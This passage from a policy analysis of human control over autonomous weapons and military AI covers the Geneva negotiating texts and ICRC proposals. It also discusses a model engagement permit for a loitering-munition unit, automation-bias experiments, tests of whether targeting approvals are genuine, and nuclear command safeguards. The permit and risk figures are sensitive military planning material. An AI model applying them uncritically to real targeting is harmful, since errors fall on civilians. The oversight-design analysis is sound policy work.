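|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", which people exercise directly or indirectly |
| Mission limits | Types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | The same, without the number of engagements |
| Changes by the machine | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | No substantial change unless a human makes or authorizes it |
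| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or similar mechanisms | Timely deactivation or neutralization |
| Place and targets | A defined perimeter and only "military objects" | No such restriction |

Norway wanted to restore the deleted limit on the number of engagements. Its delegate said that capping engagements and then requiring reauthorization was a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent. Denmark welcomed the deletion, and China wanted to keep only the limit on types of target. The ICRC pointed out that the measures were already general, since they set no maximum area or duration.

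The rule on changes by the machine raises the question of which human may authorize them. Belgium worried that an employee of the manufacturer could approve a change proposed by the weapon, and wanted the text to specify a human operating the system. Israel preferred to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL. Under that wording, a munition could add a type of target in flight without human approval, as long as the attack turned out to be lawful.

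The United States objected to the phrase "in a timely manner" in the text on deactivation because IHL sets no abstract time limits on weapons. It proposed measures "to the extent feasible" to neutralize a weapon that no longer serves its military purpose, and separate measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement. A commander facing heavy jamming could comply with that wording even with no means of recalling the weapon.

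States also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC said every autonomous weapon needs all of them, while Israel, Canada and Australia regarded them as options that depend on the circumstances. Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This wording helped the group reach agreement, but a soldier cannot follow an order that doesn't specify whether a measure is required.

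### "Meaningful", "appropriate" and the order of the words

Campaigners and many governments originally asked for "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argued that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have that control over it. The US directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the December draft in Geneva likewise used the term "context-appropriate".

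In practice, "appropriate" and "meaningful" differ in whether they imply a minimum that circumstances cannot lower. An army could argue that, under heavy jamming, it is appropriate to launch a weapon nobody can recall. Sri Lanka's delegate warned that militaries could use the operational context to lower the threshold in this way. "Meaningful" suggests that some minimum always remains but does not specify it. A text by PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, does specify one, requiring that users be able to adjust or nullify a weapon's effects if necessary. A drone that has no receiver would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. Participants in workshops held by SIPRI (2023) widely agreed that IHL permits only limited reliance on autonomous weapons, but they still disagreed about what the limits are.

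*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care", and that many delegations objected. In September, Pakistan explained that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act. A commander could act with great care and still have no way to stop the weapon.

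The chair then changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the original phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that people must keep controlling the system while it operates. Britain argued that complying with the law requires other controls besides human ones. Pakistan replied that "control" without "human" could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Norway, already unhappy with what it called a major concession, was willing to accept the new order if the rest of the package preserved the substance.

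Support for the word "human" did not predict support for limits on duration and area. China wanted to return to "human judgment and control" but also to delete the references to duration and area. A negotiator who had to choose would gain more by securing those limits than by changing the order of the words.

States disagreed about when people must exercise control. Under the chair's proposal, people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the use will comply with the law. Pakistan feared that a state could make this determination before launch and then have nothing more to do. Ireland's alternative would require people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore and Finland thought this implied constant control, which Singapore considered impossible in air defense. Norway replied that people would only need to be able to apply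 a judgement to the weapon when the law requires one.

Norway's reading is more useful for setting a threshold. Under it, a commander can leave a munition alone for an hour but must be able to act if a bus convoy turns onto the road during that time. Other states avoided any such duty. Before the report was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript. The text is non-binding, as The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported, but Washington had still sought flexibility on human judgement.

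### The ICRC's two additional paragraphs

The ICRC accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions to any binding instrument. Paragraph 35 bis would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. Paragraph 36(b) bis would restrict the use of all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

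One argument for the first paragraph concerns wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects from attack. A soldier can gain that protection in a second by dropping a rifle and raising both hands. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU that machines cannot understand such signals in context the way a human can. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violating the law.

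Its other reasons are that police might use such weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary, and that armed groups might acquire or modify them. WGCU gives the example of a swarm programmed to kill everyone wearing a red sweater.

The second paragraph deals with objects whose status can change. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a civilian bus is one only while an army uses it. In the ICRC's example, a bus that carried troops has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. Software that recognizes a bus by its shape cannot detect that change. The paragraph would also have barred software from choosing the target at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, because propane tanks there are not military by nature. The restriction reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, since a tank's crew may be trying to surrender.

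Neither paragraph would stop soldiers from killing other soldiers with drones. An operator could still target a person with a remotely operated weapon, and an autonomous weapon could destroy a tank with its crew inside.

States that find these additions too strict mostly object to any rule beyond existing law. Israel said IHL is sufficient for weapons with autonomous capabilities. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of control. The United States was willing to include measures that direct a weapon's effects against military objectives, such as adjusting the types of target, but its proposal did not limit targets to objectives that are military by nature.

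The restriction would put a force that followed it at a military disadvantage. Troops who travel in ordinary pickup trucks and shelter in houses would be safe from autonomous weapons, and an enemy that knew the rule could exploit it. But the force could still attack those trucks and houses if a person approved each target. The disadvantage is therefore greatest where jamming prevents that approval. Soldiers defending an outpost against infantry might also want a gun that fires by itself, but they are close enough to approve its targets.

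After the November conference, the ICRC repeated its call for binding rules along these lines, A News reported. Human Rights Watch also wants to prohibit systems that inherently operate without meaningful human control. A government could adopt the ICRC's two paragraphs as a national rule without waiting for a treaty. A commander can check a list of vehicle types before launch.

### A model permit for the example unit

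The following permit covers area mode, in which the unit's munitions select their own targets. All the figures are illustrative.

| Term | Model permit |
|---|---|
| Approver | The company commander, by name |
| Target types | Tanks, self-propelled howitzers and rocket launchers |
| Area | 25 square kilometers, a square five kilometers on each side |
| Duration | Two hours from the first launch |
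| Engagements | Six |
| Information before signing | Images less than 30 minutes old, expected civilian traffic and the software's tested error rate |
| Lost link | The munition may attack for 15 more minutes, then ditches |

The unit normally launches twelve munitions together, but they cannot share a count of their attacks when jammed. The simplest way to enforce a cap of six attacks is to launch six munitions and hold the other six for a second permit. The 240 munitions fired in area mode each quarter would then need 40 permits. The 360 munitions in confirm mode would need one approval each, so the unit would need up to 400 approvals a quarter, compared with 600 if a person approved every engagement.

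The limits on area and time reduce the number of civilian vehicles that the munitions encounter. Suppose that 20 civilian vehicles an hour cross the area and that the software misidentifies one in a hundred as a target. The munitions encounter 40 vehicles in two hours. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Over eight hours, with 160 vehicles, the chance rises to about 80%. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the two-hour figure falls to about 4%.

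A commander should refuse to sign at 33%, and at 4% would still have to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. The commander cannot make this calculation without a tested error rate. The cap on engagements is a safeguard in case the estimate is wrong, because it limits mistaken attacks to six.

Some events void the permit before it runs out:

| Event | Who or what detects it | Consequence |
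|---|---|---|
| The munition cannot establish its position | Its navigation software | It ditches, because it may be outside the area |
| Civilians enter the area in unexpected numbers | An observer | The commander aborts and reassesses before signing again |
| Enemy troops in the area offer to surrender | An observer or headquarters | The commander aborts; further attacks need a new permit |
| Someone changes the software or a default setting | The crew, during a check before launch | No launch until the commander has reviewed the change |
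| The approver hands over command | Headquarters | The successor must sign a new permit |

A munition can detect by itself that it has lost its position, but people have to notice a surrender, and they need a link to call off the attack. The permit is therefore cut from two hours to 15 minutes when the link fails. The unit's munitions are currently set to keep searching without a link, so the crew would have to change that setting before using the permit. Even with a working link, an abort order that arrives in the last three seconds before impact is too late.

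A change of route inside the area does not void the permit. Turkey similarly read paragraph 36(d) as allowing autonomous functions within parameters a human had already authorized, "including for self-protection and navigation". The model permit is stricter about self-protection. A munition that attacks an air-defense gun because the gun fired at it has engaged a type of target the commander did not approve.

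## Checking that human approval is a real decision

A permit protects civilians only if the commander weighs the information before signing it. Similarly, in confirm mode, the example unit's operator could approve every target the software proposes without studying the picture, and the records would show the same approvals as if the operator had studied it each time.

Armed forces usually answer this worry by saying who decides. The US Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, makes commanders the final approval authority, according to Global Security Review. A legal article in *JUSTICE* describes the same principle in the Israeli military. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026, during the war with Iran, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". None of these statements gives an outsider a way to check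 whether an approval was a real decision or a formality.

The problem is greatest with target lists, where human approval is the main safeguard. The Geneva definition leaves them out, and so does the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

### Too much trust and too little

People with automation bias may follow a machine's wrong advice, or fail to act because it raised no alarm. The opposite habit, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's good advice and can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

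In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

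Participants who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with some background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People who got every practice round wrong also switched more often than those who got every one right. These percentages measure how much people relied on the AI. Only some of that reliance was automation bias, because the advice was often correct.

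Kahn and colleagues measured the mistakes directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with advice, and civilians in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill.

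Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the comparison cannot prove it, because the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and all the cadets came from one selective academy. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. That is sensible if the description is true, but an exaggerated test report could mislead them. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. Judging by the number of rounds, this figure includes rounds in which people already had the right answer and kept it, so it is weak evidence of distrust.

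In other experiments, people's responses ranged from almost ignoring the machine to relying on it heavily. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 participants a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which it had been. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants could not check the robot's advice, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real targeting.

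*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which trainee officers watched videos of a person approaching a soldier and decided whether to shoot or hold fire. Some videos carried labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the decisions of either the 54 trainees who saw clear footage or the 27 who saw blurred footage. With clear footage, trainees chose correctly 78.6% of the time when the labels were correct and 75.9% when they were wrong. Samples this small could hide a modest effect. Still, the contrast with the robot experiment suggests that people resist bad advice better when they have evidence of their own.

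The most realistic of these experiments found aversion to AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), who co-wrote the study, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The gap was widest when expected civilian harm was high and disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

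Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns against relying on a single study. The experiment compared people's willingness to act on two sources. It did not test whether they notice a particular wrong target, which an officer who distrusts AI in general may still miss. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports a survey of officers at American war colleges that has the same limitation. The officers' trust in AI depended on its purpose, its precision and the degree of human control, but the survey did not measure whether they caught its errors.

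### What a short experiment leaves out

Experiments can show that advice causes errors, because the experimenters randomly assign who receives which advice, but they are less useful for estimating how often officers make such errors in war. In the aircraft experiments the advice was wrong about half the time, an error rate no army would accept. People may be more prone to these errors when a tool is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

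A medical experiment came closer to those conditions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. Having the mammograms in front of them did not protect the radiologists from wrong suggestions once they trusted the AI.

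Short experiments also don't measure the effects of fatigue. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian sessions about 20, so neither can show how an officer decides in the tenth hour of a night shift. The nearest evidence again comes from medicine. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* describes "alert fatigue", in which frequent, low-value alerts make clinicians less responsive. If targeting works the same way, the number of proposals an officer has already reviewed matters as much as the length of the shift.

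Over the long term, operators may also lose the skill to overrule the machine because they rarely do it. In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the experimenters took it away. An operator who takes over from a faulty targeting tool might likewise repeat its mistakes. Whether skills fade over months of use is less certain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that studies seldom raised the loss of skill and had not tested it systematically over time. Meanwhile, a force can have operators work some training shifts without the tool and practice refusing targets and aborting attacks.

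### Patriot, Lavender and Minab

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the losses partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew worse because established practice favored the automatic settings. The operators' trust in the machine is therefore an incomplete explanation, and retraining operators would not have been enough unless commanders also changed the default.

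The facts about Lavender, an Israeli system used to identify suspected militants in Gaza, are more disputed. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, recounts reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war. Many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The Israeli military rejects this description. In a statement carried by Today in the Markets, it called the system a database that analysts used to verify targets already identified. It said its procedures required assessing the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually.

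Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of seconds-long checks were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Critics see the human role as a cover. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* quotes the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who said AI let Israel achieve the results of carpet bombing while keeping the legitimacy of a data-driven campaign.

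Time-stamped approval records could establish how long the checks took, but not whether they were adequate. If commanders accepted a low level of confidence, an analyst who applied their standard slowly and carefully would still have approved many wrong targets.

In the 2026 war on Iran, American forces used Palantir's Maven system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

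Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

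Both companies' statements could be true even if the approval was a formality. Software can work as designed on an old record that lists a school as a military building, and a human can approve the result. The officials' explanations call for different remedies. More time would not have stopped an officer from approving the strike if every available source was out of date. If someone raised a warning and others ignored it, the problem was authority. Until the Pentagon publishes what the approver saw and when, outsiders can't tell how much automation bias contributed.

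### The staff needed to review a thousand targets

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If an officer spends 20 minutes reviewing each, the work takes 333 hours, so about 14 officers must be reviewing at all times. On eight-hour shifts, the force needs 42 officers.

| Review time per target | Total work for 1,000 targets | Officers needed at every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
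| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 14 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 42 |

These figures show what review would need, not what happened in Iran. Planners may have reviewed many of the targets weeks or months before the war, and some strikes, such as one on an isolated missile launcher, may have needed much less than 20 minutes of review. But the figures can still be used to question official claims. If a ministry says that officers carefully reviewed every target, it should be able to say how many officers did the reviews and how long they took.

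Fourteen officers is also a bare minimum, because they would be busy 99% of the time. Targets don't arrive evenly, so any burst would create a backlog and pressure the officers to hurry. Eighteen officers would be busy 77% of the time and could absorb some bursts.

Armies buy these systems partly to save staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that an American corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. A force that cuts its staff that far cannot also supply 42 reviewers. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes the likely result, a commander who must answer for AI-derived targets on a clock that "closes in ninety seconds".

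Review time also limits how many targets a force can attack. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that the laws of war have always relied on some restraint beyond their formal limits, and that part of it came from armies' inability to find and strike every lawful target. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people might identify 100 targets a year and an AI system 50 a day. A minimum review time would restore part of that practical limit. Military planners will see this as a disadvantage, and it could be a serious one during a large missile attack.

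### Conditions for genuine review

Having a human present is not enough. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on AI safety in healthcare, cites work arguing that a clinician who oversees an AI also needs knowledge, room to think, authority and a real opportunity to intervene. For military approvals, these needs become five conditions that an inspector can test.

Each approval should have a minimum time, based on how long trained officers take to check a similar target without the tool. Software can enforce this by keeping the approval button locked until that time has passed. But an officer can do something else while waiting, or open several targets at once so that the waiting periods overlap. The system should also record how many targets were open and which evidence the officer viewed. Officers may also come to treat the minimum as the normal time, even for difficult cases.

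The approver should have at least one piece of independent evidence, meaning evidence that did not pass through the tool. Two reports are not independent if both rely on the same old database. A subtler failure happens when software removes options before the commander sees them. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which the commander can still see the alternatives. An inspector should therefore examine some of the targets, warnings and images that the software filtered out.

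An explanation from the tool does not count as independent evidence, because it can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly prevent this.

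An approver also needs the authority to refuse. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems but offers a civilian model. According to *Beyond Automation*, the Act requires organizations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A military rule could also prohibit an attack if the approver doesn't answer. Approvers lack real authority to refuse if doing so damages their careers, or if a superior passes the target to someone more willing. An inspector can check what happened to refused targets and to the people who refused them. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures may also tell personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the senior officers who wrote the procedures are at fault.

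A force should measure how often its approvers reject the tool's proposals. A rate near zero is suspicious unless the tool is nearly perfect, but a high rate proves little, because officers may reject good proposals to meet an expected quota. It is more useful to measure whether they reject the bad proposals. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Officers could create a similar record by marking a target as lawful or unlawful before seeing the machine's recommendation, and auditors could later sample these records. This method fails if officers give a careless first answer because they know the real decision comes later.

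Inspectors can mix false proposals, such as a school bus labeled as a rocket launcher, in with real ones. These seeded test cases show directly whether approvers catch errors, and they may also reveal that a tool is getting worse, which people often fail to notice by themselves. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, only 12.5% of 48 physicians reported a decline in an AI aid's reliability without being asked, and only 37.5% did when asked directly. But seeded cases fail if operators learn to recognize them or start to assume that anything odd is a test. The system must also make it technically impossible to fire at a seeded target. That is difficult to guarantee on a live weapon, so forces may have to run the tests on target lists or in simulators.

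### Applying the conditions to the example unit

In the hypothetical unit, operators review 360 proposals a quarter in confirm mode. If all twelve munitions in a launch found targets within two minutes, a one-minute minimum per review would create 12 minutes of work, so the unit would need six operators or would have to stagger its launches.

If testing has shown that 5% of the software's proposals are wrong, the unit should expect about 18 wrong proposals a quarter. If its operators refused only four proposals, they probably approved at least 14 wrong ones. If they refused 18, they may have caught every error, but refusing 18 at random would catch only about one.

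Seeded cases can distinguish these possibilities only if there are enough of them. If inspectors insert 20 false proposals in a quarter and the operators catch all 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If the operators catch 60 out of 60, the upper limit falls to 5%. But one proposal in seven would then be a test, and operators would soon expect them. The unit could instead run 20 tests a quarter and combine the results from three quarters, provided that neither the operators nor the software had changed much over that period.

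## Setting the threshold for nuclear and other strategic decisions

A president warned of incoming missiles may have less information than an officer approving a target list, who may at least have an image of the target. The president has minutes to decide and depends on sensor data, analysts' interpretation of it, and the responses planners have prepared. Software can influence all three before the president decides.

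Ford (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that most people think first of leaders letting a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, described a more gradual problem in October 2026. AI is spreading into early warning, information gathering and reconnaissance, and Geiss finds it hard to tell when people would lose control, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

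### Five steps from warning to launch

The table divides a nuclear decision into five steps and shows what a law would still allow if all it did was ban AI from making "launch decisions."

| Step | What people do now | What AI could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Watch satellites and radars for signs of an attack | Decide which signals are missiles and discard the rest |
| Assessment | Judge whether the attack is real and who launched it | Estimate the probability of an attack and name the attacker |
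| Options | Prepare possible responses for the leader | Choose targets, rank the plans and leave some out |
| Order | Decide, and prove that the order is genuine | Recommend an answer |
| Execution | Check the order and launch | Pass on the order, or replace the crews who carry it out |

The ban fully protects only the choice at the fourth step. A leader who receives a single plan and a report of "95% confidence" can formally refuse the plan but has little reason to. The ban may also not cover the last step, because a machine that launches missiles on a president's order arguably makes no decision. Yet launch crews are also a safeguard, because they can question an order that is garbled or makes no sense.

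### What nuclear-armed states have promised

The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, collects governments' statements in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. These are the most specific:

| Date | Who | Key words | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defense ministry's AI strategy |
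| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Joint working paper |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement after a meeting |
| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in a defense act |
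| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Speech in Geneva |
| May 2026 | United States | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | National report |
| 2026 | Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | National report |

The three Western governments submitted their paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The paper has the broadest wording, because "informing" covers warning, assessment and options, and "executing" covers the launch crews. The Biden–Xi statement applies only to the order. Congress covered execution but wrote that AI "should not compromise" the principle, which is weaker than a prohibition.

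Even the broad wording covers only "critical" actions, and each government decides for itself which those are. A ministry could regard software that filters out radar noise as routine, although that software determines what the warning officer sees.

The American report of May 2026 promises a human in the loop "in all cases" but no longer refers to "all actions critical to" informing the president. A single analyst anywhere in the process would satisfy the literal wording. The Arms Control Association treats the report as reaffirming existing policy, and the report's drafters may not have intended a change.

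China's white paper of November 2025 calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", and Pakistan supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The factsheet lists no statement from Israel or North Korea. The major nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions, and as of July 2026 they were not discussing how to apply or enforce the principle.

### The votes at the United Nations

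In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on December 1 by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions*. China abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, found it unsurprising that no nuclear weapon state voted in favor.

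The General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as well as the decision to launch. It also urged nuclear powers to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so even the demand is not binding.

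The same resolution notes the promises that Biden, Xi, France and Britain had already made. It asks governments to show how they put their promises into practice, and a state may support human control but refuse to let others supervise how it runs its arsenal. A vote against the resolution therefore does not imply support for automated launch.

The subject returned to the Assembly's agenda in 2026, and in October an Indian delegate told the disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide on nuclear use (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). On December 4 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, at a meeting that all nine of those states boycotted (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference,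 warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control*, 2026).

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on November 19, 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

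The first part, taken literally, would apply to every target that an autonomous weapon selects, and US policy does not go that far. Later in the interview, Bessent said more narrowly that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could meet this narrower standard by starting an operation and leaving the rest to machines.

The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a different account, reporting that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is a proposal, and the quoted words do not mention military decisions. Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), a reposted Epoch Times story.

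VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

The narrower Biden–Xi statement is better documented. The White House published it and an official Chinese summary echoed it, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported at the time. A negotiator could cite the statement to both governments today. Bessent's version could at most reopen the discussion, though it has the advantage of covering more than nuclear weapons.

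### The Senate's ban and the Gillibrand proposal

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a stricter rule into its draft of the annual defense bill, which also contains broader rules on autonomous weapons. The draft would prohibit using AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. A separate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed on June 2 would also ban AI from targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee left out the targeting ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

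The ban's scope is unclear. If a president orders a launch because an AI system has reported incoming missiles, a critic could say that the military used AI "for" the decision. The Pentagon would probably answer that the president decided and the software only supplied information. Unless Congress says otherwise, the Pentagon's reading is likely to prevail in practice, and the ban would barely restrict the first three steps.

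Gillibrand's proposal extends to the third step, targeting. Targeting deserves protection because the choice of targets largely determines how many people die and whether the enemy still has a reason to stop. A president with minutes to decide can hardly rebuild a plan that software assembled.

Opponents can reply that planners have long used computers to match warheads to targets, and that a broad ban might prohibit useful tools, such as one that warns when a city is downwind of a target. It is also hard to define where targeting begins, because an AI system that finds a mobile launcher in satellite images has completed much of the targeting before a planner is involved. A narrower rule could let software search and calculate but require named people to choose every target and record their reasons, preferably in peacetime.

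### How often an alarm is right

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A warning sensor detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. These figures are invented, but they show why most of an accurate sensor's alarms can still be false.

In a million days there would be one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 101 would be real. In symbols, the chance that an alarm is right is

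(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

A state could add a second sensor with the same error rates and act only if both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, both would give false alarms on the same day only once in 100 million days. Over that period there would be 100 attacks, and both sensors would detect 98 of them. So 98 out of 99 double alarms, about 99%, would be real. But the pair would miss about 2% of attacks, compared with 1% for a single sensor.

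This improvement depends entirely on the two warnings being independent. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine and a radar detects an object in flight, so ordinary faults rarely cause false alarms in both. But if the same AI model interprets both signals, an unfamiliar pattern in the data could lead it to falsely report missiles from both. An intruder who altered the model could cause the same error on purpose.

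| Share of each sensor's false alarms that come from a shared fault | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 9% |
| All | 1% |

If the shared fault causes 1% of each sensor's false alarms, it produces a double false alarm about once in a million days, as often as a real attack occurs. Nobody could find such a fault by watching the system work, because each sensor raises a false alarm of any kind only about once in 27 years. A government therefore has to ensure independence by designing the two systems separately, with different software, different training data and preferably different suppliers.

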